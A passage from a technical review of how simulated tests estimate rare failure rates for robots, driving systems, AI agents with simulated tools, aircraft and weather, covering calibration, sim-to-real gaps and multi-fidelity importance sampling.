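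The policy inserted the original plug in 96% of simulated attempts and 90% of real ones. It inserted one printed CrashShape of the plug in 25% of simulated attempts and 22.5% of real ones, and another in 45% of simulated attempts and 55% of real ones, with 40 real trials for each CrashShape. Another test used a grasping policy and one printed CrashShape each of a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, with 20 trials per object. The grasping policy's real success rate fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver.

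All four printed shapes caused real failures, but with so few shapes, the true precision could still be as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Retraining gives better evidence that the failures have the same cause in simulation and reality. Goel and colleagues retrained the insertion policy in simulation on each CrashShape, and its real success rate rose to 90% on the first and 82.5% on the second. Training against a quirk of the simulator would probably not have helped the real robot. Goel and colleagues caution that Isaac Gym only approximates contact and friction, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

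*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google DeepMind that used a generative model, but no rollouts, to predict how much a robot arm's success rate would drop under conditions it had not encountered in training. The team took photographs from the start of ordinary episodes and used an image generator to change one thing in each, such as the colour of the light. They then measured how far each edited image lay from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The predicted failure rate was the share of images beyond a set distance.

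Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under twelve conditions: three light colours, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing close to the table, and a different table height. The average gap between predicted and real success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The researchers consider this roughly within the noise of 20 trials per condition, which seems generous for the second policy, because chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 9 points. The ranking of the conditions was more useful. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would matter much more than having a person close to the table. The height change cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

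The edited images have errors that could produce spurious failures. Changing the colour of the light leaves the shadows unchanged, and an added object can look different from the robot's two cameras. These errors seem to have done little harm in this test, since predictions from real photographs of the same conditions were no more accurate (20 and 21 points), though the predictions from photographs used far fewer images. But the researchers chose the twelve conditions themselves, and a search through thousands of edits that kept only the worst would probably favour images that the generator had drawn badly. The method also misses any change that doesn't show in a picture, such as a heavier object.

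The closest test of a learned simulator is a later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which ran whole episodes inside a video model. The researchers generated scenes that each combined a hazard with an ambiguous instruction for a two-armed robot. A language model discarded scenes in which the danger was obvious from the image or the instruction alone. The robot's policy then acted in the generated video for eight seconds.

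In one simulated rollout, a robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers staged both scenes with props, the real robot did the same. A search in a video model can therefore find real failures without risking an injury. The search's precision can't be estimated, because the researchers did not report how many scenes they generated, how many looked unsafe, or how many they tried and failed to reproduce.

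The study also contains signs that precision is well below 100%. In one generated video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. On ordinary tasks, the policies succeeded less often in the video model than in reality, so some simulated failures must have been spurious.

### Agents whose tools are simulated

The same question arises when another model simulates the tools that language-model agents use. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools, such as email and banking services, in 144 test cases. A case takes about 15 minutes this way, compared with about eight hours to build a real test environment, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures to be real-world risks.

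The 68.8% is therefore an estimate of precision, but a looser one than the track and robot tests provide, because it reflects reviewers' judgments of realism rather than outcomes with real tools. The survey calls the remaining 31.2% the false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags, which could be much smaller or larger.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) has since compared simulated tools directly with real ones. Seven language models were given the current state of a software system, a tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the system's new state. Their predictions were checked against the results of executing the code. The models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time when the call should have changed nothing, but 10% to 23% of the time when it should have changed something. When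 the call should have made one change, 36% to 72% of the predicted states were right. When it should have made five, at most 4% were right, and many models predicted no change at all.

This is a serious weakness for failure tests, because an agent usually does damage by changing something, such as by deleting files, sending messages or moving money. The error is hard to see from the replies. GLM-5, one of the seven models, gave exactly the right reply to 82% of state-changing calls but got the new state right in only 21%. After a correct reply, the agent carries on normally while the simulated system drifts from what the real one would contain. Later steps may then show damage that would not have occurred in reality, or hide damage that would have.

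These figures probably overstate the practical problem. Liu and colleagues required the whole state to match exactly, including timestamps that no model could predict, and ran the models without extended reasoning. But they also made the task easier by supplying the correct state before every call. In an ordinary simulated rollout, the model has to work from its own earlier predictions. At 23% accuracy per call, the state would be exactly right after three changes only about 1% of the time.

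Simulators are also weak at reproducing real error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents that use personal apps, compared two simulations of 14 tools from the office app Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. A simulation based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes and formats. A code simulation built from observations of the tools' behavior produced replies about three times as similar to the real ones. This matters for failure search because testers often want to see how an agent reacts to an unexpected error.

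In many tests a language model also plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of these simulated users with 451 real people on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. A search using simulated users like these would have low recall, because it would miss failures that happen only with more difficult people.

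In a survey of 40 benchmarks, Li and colleagues find higher rates of unsafe behaviour in those with more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. Simplified environments may miss failures, but differences in the benchmarks' tasks and scoring could also explain the gap. Only one benchmark uses a language model to simulate the tools, so the comparison is mostly between different kinds of hand-built environment.

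### Searching with the wrong probabilities

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their importance-sampling method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when the nominal distribution is wrong. They ran no road tests, so their highway experiment can't confirm this. Their claim's truth depends on whether the simulator is wrong about how often conditions occur, p(x), or about what happens under them, f(x).

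The earlier simulator, whose pushes had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, gets the frequency of pushes wrong but the robot's response to them right. In this simulator, the cross-entropy method settles on an average push of 1.55, compared with 1.56 under the true distribution. Every fall the method finds is real, because the robot still falls exactly when the sum exceeds 15, although the computed probability is 15 times too low. The simulator with the faulty feet gets the frequency of pushes exactly right but the robot's response wrong, and 10 of its 11 falls are spurious.

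O'Kelly and colleagues are therefore right about precision as long as the response is correct, but recall can still be low. If the rare shoves of size 30 described earlier occur in reality, a search guided by the simulator's normal distribution will return ten pushes of 1.5 and never try a shove, even if the simulator would show the resulting fall correctly. Using wide, flat ranges instead of realistic frequencies reduces this risk, but the search then spends more time on conditions that hardly ever occur.

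The experiments on physical machines support this reasoning. Fremont and colleagues drew the pedestrian's timing from uniform ranges that did not represent how people cross roads, and Goel and colleagues used no nominal distribution. The failures they found still carried over to the physical machines. But both simulators were hand-written, and the same geometric rules apply to a plug and socket whether their shapes are strange or ordinary.

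A learned simulator learns how often conditions occur, p(x), and how the system responds to them, f(x), from the same records. Its responses are least reliable under conditions that the records rarely contain, which are the conditions a search for rare failures explores. Where p(x) is wrong, f(x) may be wrong too. One sign of this is that the driving world model trained on accidents produced false collisions more often in footage resembling accidents than in routine driving. In *EnvSimBench*, models simulating tools gave the wrong response to most of the calls that can do damage.

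In traffic simulations, it can also be hard to tell which part is wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues included the other drivers' network weights in x, so their calculation treats a driver unlike any real person as unlikely rather than impossible, even though any crash that driver causes is spurious. They limited how far the weights could move, which reduces this risk but also keeps the search away from real drivers who behave differently from everyone in the recordings.

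## Do simulated failure rates match observed ones?

Repeating a simulated failure a few times on a test track can show that it is real. A simulated failure rate is harder to check because researchers also have to measure the rate in the reference environment. They have mostly done this for robot arms, which fail so often that a few dozen trials give a usable figure. Comparisons at the low failure rates that matter for cars are much scarcer, and in the best-known ones, the developers had already adjusted the simulator to match the observed rate.

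### Robot arms that often fail

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Google DeepMind study that found unsafe behaviour inside a video model, also compared ordinary success rates. It covers eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials in all. For ordinary conditions, the researchers used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with typing errors or in another language. They started the video model from the robot's first camera images, let the policy act for eight seconds, and had people judge whether it succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately and rose and fell with the real rates, but were too low.

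Whether simulated and observed failure rates match depends on the measure. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The mean absolute error, which is the average gap between simulated and real rates, is 27 percentage points. A rank correlation compares only the order of the rates. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Here it is 0.5, because the second and third policies switch places in simulation.

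The Veo researchers used a measure that also reflects how much a swap matters. For each policy, it finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest real gap between that policy and any of them, and averages these gaps over all policies. In the example, the swapped policies differ by only 5 points in reality, so the result is 3.3 points. A developer choosing which version to release could accept that error, but someone who needs the actual failure rate could not use this simulator.

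The researchers also used an image editor to change the scenes in four ways, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. They laid a coloured cloth on the table, added a small or a large soft toy, or asked the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. For the best version of the policy, the video model predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least and the unfamiliar object would lower it most, and real trials then confirmed this. The rank measure was 0.06, or 6 points. The ordinary correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, it rests on very few data points.

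*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) came closer to the actual rates, but its reference was a physics simulator, RoboTwin, and not a real robot. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, in plain scenes and in scenes with unfamiliar surface textures, with ten episodes per combination (240 in total). The researchers fed the recorded actions to two world models, and people who did not know which model had made a video judged whether the task succeeded.

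| | Ctrl-World (an earlier model) | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average error, keeping the sign | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

Ctrl-World was too optimistic, like the arm models described earlier, but the Veo model was too pessimistic, so the direction of the error has to be measured for each simulator.

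DreamTrue tries to remove the optimism without collecting new failures. It alters recorded actions so that a grasp might miss, has the world model generate the result, and trains a second model on human labels of visible faults, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the world model for videos without such faults. On another robot's data, this training cut the share of videos with a faulty interaction from 48% to 6%. However, the table compares two world models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in success rates came from this training.

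Li and colleagues also made the test easier by using actions that the policies had chosen while looking at RoboTwin's images, so the policies never had to react to errors in the generated video. A policy running inside the world model would have to react to them, and errors could build up. Ma and colleagues found that, over 40 seconds, videos from general-purpose models often began plausibly but then failed to keep the camera viewpoint or the identity of objects consistent. Good agreement over eight seconds may therefore not extend to longer tasks.

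Testers also cannot rely on video quality as a substitute for comparing outcomes. Ma and colleagues had people score generated rollouts, mainly by whether they ended the same way as the paired real run, then checked which automatic measures predicted that score. A measure of whether objects keep their appearance correlated with it at 0.88. A measure of background steadiness correlated with it at −0.45, because a model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture gets an excellent score on that measure.

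### From 30% to one in a million

The success rates in these studies mostly reflect common events, such as a clumsy grasp. As the ten-push example showed, a simulator can be nearly accurate for common failures but badly wrong for rare ones, and neither a rank correlation nor a mean error would reveal this.

The simulator whose pushes have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 underestimates the probability of the one-in-a-million fall by a factor of 15, but it predicts common falls well. Suppose three robots fall when the sum of the pushes exceeds 0, 1.66 and 4.05, which happens in 50%, 30% and 10% of real rollouts. In the simulator, the rates are 50%, 28% and 7.7%. It ranks the robots correctly, and its mean error of 1.4 points is a fifth of DreamTrue's.

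False failures cause an even larger error. DreamTrue showed 11 of 96 successes as failures (11.5%) and 12 of 144 failures as successes (8.3%). These mistakes almost cancel at this test's 60% failure rate, so the average error was only 0.42 points. For a policy that fails once in a million episodes, false failures would far outnumber real ones, as false collisions did in the driving models. At the same error rates, the simulated failure rate would be 11.5%, more than 100,000 times too high.

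Ranking policies would also be harder. A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes would have a simulated failure rate of 11.54%, and one that fails once in a million, 11.46%. Telling them apart would take over a million rollouts of each. The 11.5% false-failure rate comes from three tasks and four mediocre policies, and a much better policy might succeed in cleaner ways that are easier to reproduce. But a test at 60% can't show that the false failures would disappear.

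Mean absolute error is also the wrong measure for rare failures. If a policy fails once in a million episodes, a simulator that never shows a failure is off by only 0.0001 percentage points. The ratio of the simulated rate to the observed rate is the useful measure for rates this low, and it requires enough real failures to estimate the observed rate reliably.

### Crash rates in simulated traffic

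Road traffic offers the best opportunity to compare simulated and observed failure rates, because police record crashes among human drivers. Ordinary traffic simulators are poorly suited to this comparison. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports five million 400-metre runs of the same simple driving policy in each of two simulators. The policy never crashed in SUMO, a widely used simulator whose rules are meant to avoid accidents, but it crashed 276 times in a simulator that the researchers had fitted to recorded driving. By the 3/n rule, the crash rate in SUMO is at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, so the rate in the fitted simulator is at least 90 times as high.

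Two later projects compared simulated crash rates with recorded ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presented NeuralNDE, a learned simulator of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, as a small town full of human drivers, then added Autoware, an open-source driving system, to the same traffic.

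| Simulated traffic | Simulated crash rate | Recorded crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers at the roundabout (Yan and colleagues) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per km | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ per km |
| Human drivers in Mcity (Liu and colleagues) | 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile (Michigan, 2016–2021) |
| Autoware in Mcity (Liu and colleagues) | 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile | none |

The simulated and observed rates in the first two rows agree to within 3%, but in both cases the simulator was fitted to the recorded crashes, so the agreement is not an independent test of its accuracy.

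In NeuralNDE, a neural network predicts where all the vehicles will be 0.4 seconds later. Its training data contain very few crashes, and left to itself it generates far too many. So whenever it predicts a collision, a second module decides at random whether to let it happen. If not, another network moves the vehicles apart. Yan and colleagues set the probability of acceptance by running the simulator, comparing the result with the records, and updating

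new acceptance probability = old acceptance probability × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate).

If an acceptance probability of 10% makes the simulated crash rate 50 times too high, the next value tried is 0.2%. The calibration repeats this step until the simulated and observed rates match, then adjusts the probability for each type of crash so that the mix of types matches too. The 3% gap therefore depends on how long the adjusting continued, and it can't show whether the simulator would have predicted the rate without the records.

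The Mcity simulator instead produces crashes by adding human error to drivers whose rules would normally keep them from colliding. At each moment, a driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues scaled the probability of each kind of error up or down, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crashes matched the records. In an earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), they write that this calibration also covered the crash rate, using five years of Michigan data.

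The recorded rates are also less exact than the agreement suggests. Even 400 recorded crashes at a roundabout would leave a random error of 5%. The Michigan rate is a debatable target for Mcity because it averages over all kinds of road, while Mcity has three roundabouts and six sets of traffic lights in a small area. The recorded rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout, converted to a per-mile rate, is about 65 times the state average. That ratio exaggerates the difference for a whole town, since few miles are driven inside roundabouts, but it shows how much the choice of target can matter.

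Quantities the researchers did not adjust make a better test. NeuralNDE also reproduced the severity of crashes and how closely vehicles passed in near misses. The near-miss match is weaker evidence than the severity match, because near misses are common enough to appear in the recordings of the same roundabout that the network learned from.

### Predicting crashes without crash records

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise a recent simulator for reaching a reasonable crash rate only after applying an acceptance rate that changed its own prediction by several orders of magnitude. Their description fits NeuralNDE. They blame the usual assumption that drivers' deviations from their expected behaviour are normally distributed.

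Their model has a neural network predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration. They then divide each actual deviation from the mean by the predicted standard deviation. The probability δ that the result is larger than σ, in either direction, follows

δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where a > 0 sets the scale and k < 0 sets how heavy the tail is. With the values fitted to forward acceleration at one German motorway site (a = 2.21, k = −0.223), deviations beyond five standard deviations occur about 0.5% of the time. A normal distribution puts them at one in 1.7 million. Over all their datasets, the normal distribution underestimated such deviations by a factor of about 70,000 on average, while the new formula was within about 12%.

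Chen and colleagues report that a traffic simulator using this formula reproduces crash rates consistent with real statistics, without later correction. This test is more demanding than the two above because the formula was fitted to everyday driving, so the crash rate is a prediction. But "consistent" is a loose standard. Chen and colleagues say few simulators get even the order of magnitude right, so a result within a factor of a few would count as progress. The result also depends on the tail following the formula beyond the largest recorded deviations, where fitted curves are least reliable, as the earlier heavy-tailed examples showed.

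### Predicting the crash rate of a new driver

A developer wants to know the crash rate of a new policy, but the existing crash records come from human drivers. Of the simulated rates in the crash table, only Autoware's is a prediction for a new policy. The estimate is 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one crash every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. It came from roughly 3,500 laps of Mcity, in which importance sampling made dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more frequent.

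A simulator that matches the human crash rate can still give the wrong crash rate for a driving policy. A crash in the Mcity simulator usually requires one driver to make an error and another to fail to avoid the consequences. Suppose that real human drivers make a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and others fail to avoid a crash 3% of the time. The crash rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. A simulator with an error every 1,000 miles and a 0.3% chance that others fail to avoid the crash gives the same rate, so no adjustment to the total can distinguish the two. If the other drivers are replaced with a policy that fails to avoid a crash after 10% of these errors, its real crash rate is 10⁻⁵ per mile, but its simulated rate is 10⁻⁴.

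Liu and colleagues also matched crash types, which narrows the possibilities somewhat, but these too come from crashes between human drivers. People may also drive differently around an autonomous car, as Yan and colleagues point out.

There is good evidence that this version of Autoware drives badly. In separate prepared tests, it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and 71% of cases where an oncoming vehicle entered its lane. Its crash rate is less certain. *TeraSim* (2025) gave an earlier estimate from the same simulation platform of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, over 2,000 times the human rate it used, 1.86 × 10⁻⁶. More than half of the difference between that ratio and the later one comes from the different human rate.

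Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real car on the Mcity track, where it crashed in several ways consistent with the simulation. But the other cars existed only in software, and the system received their exact positions instead of having to detect them. The track runs therefore tested whether a real car moves like the simulated one, but not the behaviour of other drivers. At one crash in 330 miles, measuring the real rate would not take many miles, but nobody would let such a system crash repeatedly into real traffic.

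### Aircraft

One advantage of the encounter models that Lincoln Laboratory built from radar data is that their simulated near-collision rates are predictions that later records could contradict. The radar data determine how often aircraft meet, and at what speeds and angles, but not how many of those meetings end in a near-collision under a given warning system.

The simulation of 75 million encounters mentioned earlier predicted that near-collisions would be 17% less likely with ACAS X than with the older TCAS. Checking this against records would be slow, because distinguishing a 17% drop from chance at two standard errors would require about 250 recorded near-collisions under TCAS and an equal amount of flying under ACAS X.

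### Weather

Weather researchers can run a trusted physics model of the atmosphere for as many simulated years as their computers allow and count the heat waves. This gives them a reference rate that researchers studying robots and traffic mostly lack.

Simulating rare events takes a lot of computation. According to *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), a physics model must simulate at least ten times an event's return time to sample it accurately. For a once-in-1,000-years heat wave, that means 10,000 simulated years, which would contain about ten such heat waves and give a relative error of around 30%.

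An emulator, a neural network that imitates the physics model, is far faster. The researchers trained one on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a global climate model. A training set of that length has a 90% chance of containing no once-in-1,000-year heat wave. If the researchers relied on the emulator to estimate the probability, it would have to generate heat waves stronger than any in its training data, and at the right rate.

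The emulator only has to predict which runs of PlaSim are heading towards a heat wave, which is easier than simulating the heat wave itself. Many runs proceed side by side, and at set times an algorithm copies some and stops others, much as in multilevel splitting. The emulator's fast forecasts guide the choice of which runs to copy, while PlaSim's equations produce the heat waves.

The method of Subedi and colleagues samples extreme Julys from the emulator itself, so if the emulator makes heat waves too mild, the estimated probability is too low. The guided method does not count the emulator's own heat waves. The same fault would instead lead it to copy the wrong runs, which wastes computation, makes the estimate noisier, and could miss a kind of heat wave that develops from an unusual start.

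The guided method's estimate is still only as accurate as PlaSim. Researchers can check PlaSim against weather records for ordinary summers and moderately rare heat waves, but a century of records at a single location has only about a 10% chance of including a once-in-1,000-year heat wave.

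## How can a few real tests correct the simulator's answer?

A simulated failure rate can be wrong because the simulator has the wrong frequency for a condition, or because it predicts the wrong system response to that condition. In the formula for p_fail, the nominal distribution p(x) gives the frequency, and the response determines whether f(x) ≤ γ. A staged test, in which the tester sets up a condition and watches what the system does, can correct an error in the response but not in the frequency, because the tester chose the condition.

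Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis of connected and automated vehicles*, separate occurrence from response when they compute the accident rate of a car that another driver cuts in front of. Occurrence is the distribution of the gap and the closing speed at the moment of the cut-in, which they take as known from recordings of ordinary driving. Response is how close the two cars then get, which must be measured with a road test or a detailed simulation. They use all their tests to measure the response.

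### Staged tests of the ten pushes

In the ten-push example, a simulator whose pushes have a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 gives a p_fail of 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, but the true value is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the tester also has the real robot on a rig that can apply any ten pushes.

The faulty simulator still shows where to test. Its most likely fall also comes from ten pushes of 1.5, so the tester draws 540 sets of pushes from a proposal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The tester then applies them to the real robot and sees about 270 falls.

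The estimate depends on which p(x) goes into the importance weights. With the true distribution of pushes, the estimate is close to 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of 10%. With the distribution that the simulator learned, it is again close to 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 15 times too low even though all 270 falls happened to a real robot.

Records of ordinary operation correct this error, even if they contain no falls. As calculated earlier, 500 ordinary rollouts determine the standard deviation to within about 1%, and therefore p_fail to within about a quarter. So 540 staged runs and 500 ordinary ones could together measure a one-in-a-million failure probability, which would take 95 million runs of plain testing. This again assumes that the pushes are normal and independent.

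### Letting the simulator choose the tests

This way of dividing the work is called multi-fidelity importance sampling, and Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, introduced it for expensive engineering models. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, describe the usual steps:

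1. Run the cheap model under many conditions and keep those under which it fails.
2. Fit a mixture of normal distributions to these failures and use it as the proposal q(x).
3. Draw a small number of conditions from q(x) and run the trusted model under each.
4. Average the weights p(x)/q(x) of the conditions under which the trusted model failed.

The fast model affects the answer only through the choice of q(x). Peherstorfer and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if nothing is known about the fast model's accuracy, as long as q(x) gives some probability to every failure that can occur, which is the usual condition for importance sampling. In their tests, the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than importance sampling with the slow model alone.

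A simulator can be quite wrong about the response and still be nearly as useful for choosing a proposal. Suppose the robot falls in the simulator when the pushes sum to 13.5 instead of 15. The simulator's failure probability is then nine times too high. A proposal centred on its most likely fall has a mean of 1.35 per push, and reaching 10% error takes 650 trusted runs, compared with 540 if the simulator had the correct threshold.

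Spurious failures do more damage, but only by wasting runs. In the simulator with badly modelled feet, ten of every eleven falls come from alternating pushes that would not topple the real robot. If the tester divides the trusted runs equally between the two kinds of fall, reaching 10% error takes about 1,200 runs. If the tester divides them in proportion to the simulated probabilities, only one run in eleven goes to the real kind, and the total rises to nearly 7,000. Both estimates are still right on average, because a run that doesn't end in a real fall contributes zero.

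A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to divide it between improving the simulator and doing more trusted runs. Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, calculate the balance that needs the least computation for a given error. The best fast model was less accurate than engineers would normally demand, and using it made their examples up to ten times faster. For the robot above, improving the simulator until it showed falls at exactly 15 would save 110 trusted runs.

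### Adding a correction to the simulator's estimate

The steps above throw away the simulator's own estimate. Another approach keeps it and uses the trusted runs to measure how far off it is. Let 1_ref(x) equal 1 if the policy fails under x in the reference environment and 0 otherwise, and let 1_sim(x) be the same for the simulator. Then

p_fail = E_p[ 1_sim(X) ] + E_p[ 1_ref(X) − 1_sim(X) ].

The first term is the simulator's failure probability. In the second term, the difference is +1 for a missed failure, −1 for a spurious failure, and 0 whenever the two environments agree. With importance weights, the estimate becomes

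p̂ = (1/M) · Σ 1_sim(x̃) · w(x̃) + (1/N) · Σ [ 1_ref(x) − 1_sim(x) ] · w(x),

where the first sum runs over M cheap rollouts and the second over N conditions tried in both environments, with M much larger than N.

For example, the earlier simulator whose margin is off by a random amount with standard deviation 1 produces 3.05 falls per million rollouts. Of these, 2.31 are spurious, and the simulator also misses 0.31 real falls per million. The correction is therefore 0.31 − 2.31 = −2.00, which gives the true rate of 1.05 per million.

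The correction can be much noisier than a direct estimate. In this example, most of the spurious falls happen when the pushes add up to less than 15, where the weights are large. A sum of 12.5 has over 40 times the weight of a sum of 15. With the proposal centred on 1.5, the correction alone would take about 39,000 trusted runs to reach 10% error, while a direct estimate, which averages the trusted falls and ignores the simulator's estimate, takes 540. If the simulated margin were off by only 0.1, the corrected estimate would take about 160 runs. A correction reduces the number of trusted runs needed only when the simulator agrees with the reference environment about nearly every failure.

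In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove that the two-term estimate is less noisy than the one-term estimate as long as the simulator's term and the correction term are not too negatively correlated. Spurious failures create negative correlation because each one raises the simulator's term and lowers the correction term.

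In their method, the cheap model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at any x and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They fit it to the trusted runs themselves:

1. Run the trusted model at a few starting points and fit the Gaussian process to the results.
2. Use it to compute the probability of failure at each of ten million draws from p(x), and build a proposal concentrated on the draws that are likely to fail.
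3. Mix in a share of the nominal distribution, at most 30% and shrinking over time.
4. Draw five new conditions from the mixture, run the trusted model under each, refit, and repeat.
5. Compute the two-term estimate, using all the trusted runs for the correction.

Older methods use one set of trusted runs to fit the fast model and a separate set to estimate the probability. This method uses every run for both.

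| Test | Inputs | True failure probability | Trusted runs until the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function with four failure regions, easier threshold | 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | about 100 |
| The same function, harder threshold | 2 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200 |
| Bending of a loaded beam | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 75 |
| Shaft under bending and twisting | 5 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | fewer than 100 |

These are very small numbers of runs. On the test function, estimates from the same trusted runs without the simulator's term were consistently too low. But the "trusted models" were short formulas with two to five inputs. Renganathan and Booth warn that both the Gaussian process and their way of building the proposal scale poorly to many inputs, and the highway test of O'Kelly and colleagues had 500. The method also needs a known p(x), so it can correct errors in the simulator's response but not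 in how often the inputs occur.

### Failures where the simulator shows none

Suppose the real robot falls when the pushes add up to more than 15 or less than −15, but the simulator shows only the falls above 15. A proposal built from the simulator's failures then never tests the negative side, so the estimate is half the true value, as in the earlier two-sided example. The correction term can't fix this, because it measures disagreement only where someone has run a trusted test.

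Renganathan and Booth mix in the nominal distribution to guard against this. On the test function, their five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method found all four within 45 runs. They also prove that the method samples everywhere if given unlimited runs. With few runs, the protection comes mostly from the fitted model, which can extrapolate a smoothly changing margin into untested regions. As with the earlier mixtures, the nominal share helps little with very rare failures, since at most 150 of 500 trusted runs come from p(x).

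Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use a proposal that never excludes a condition outright. Its density is proportional to

p(x) · exp( −ℓ · tanh(h(x)) ),

where h(x) is the cheap model's margin, negative for failures, and ℓ sets how strongly the proposal favours them. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so even conditions that look perfectly safe keep some probability. In one of their tests the cheap model is a neural network that has learned to solve a heat equation, which makes it a small learned simulator.

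However, this proposal never samples conditions that look very safe to the cheap model more often than they occur in ordinary operation. If the simulator misses all the falls on the negative side, fewer than one in a million trusted runs will reach one. If one of 540 runs did, that fall would have a weight of at least 1 and would raise the estimate to at least 1/540, nearly 900 times the true rate.

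The 3/n rule applies to failures that the simulator never shows, where n counts only trusted runs drawn from ordinary operation. A bound of one in a million therefore takes three million such runs, however good the simulator is elsewhere. A tester can do better only with outside knowledge of where the missing failures might be, for example from crash reports or a second simulator built differently.

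### Prediction-powered inference

When failures are common, a tester can draw the real tests at random from ordinary conditions and use the simulator to make them go further. This approach corrects errors in occurrence as well as response, since nobody picks the conditions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

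(average simulated score over many extra runs) + (average of real score − simulated score over a few paired runs).

This is the two-term formula with every weight equal to 1. Suppose a simulated arm succeeds in 70% of 700 extra runs. In 60 paired tests, the simulated arm succeeds 72% of the time and the real arm 55%. The correction is −17 points, so the estimated real success rate is 53%.

The method also produces a confidence interval whose guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, though a poor simulator gives a wide interval. The guarantee does assume that the paired tests and the extra simulated runs come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while most of their extra simulated runs used objects from a library of 3D models.

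Two policies were tested on a real arm in batches of 60 paired trials. Each trial received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions for the object | 0.59 | over 20% |
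| General policy, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

For the first policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. With real trials alone, the researchers would have needed over a quarter more than the 60 they ran to get the same width. Further simulations would have helped little, because the remaining width came mainly from having only 60 paired trials.

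The last row of the table suggests the problem with rare failures. Without the hardest position, the general policy did well on nearly every kind of object, in simulation and in reality. The simulator could not predict the small differences that remained, so the simulated scores carried no information about the real ones.

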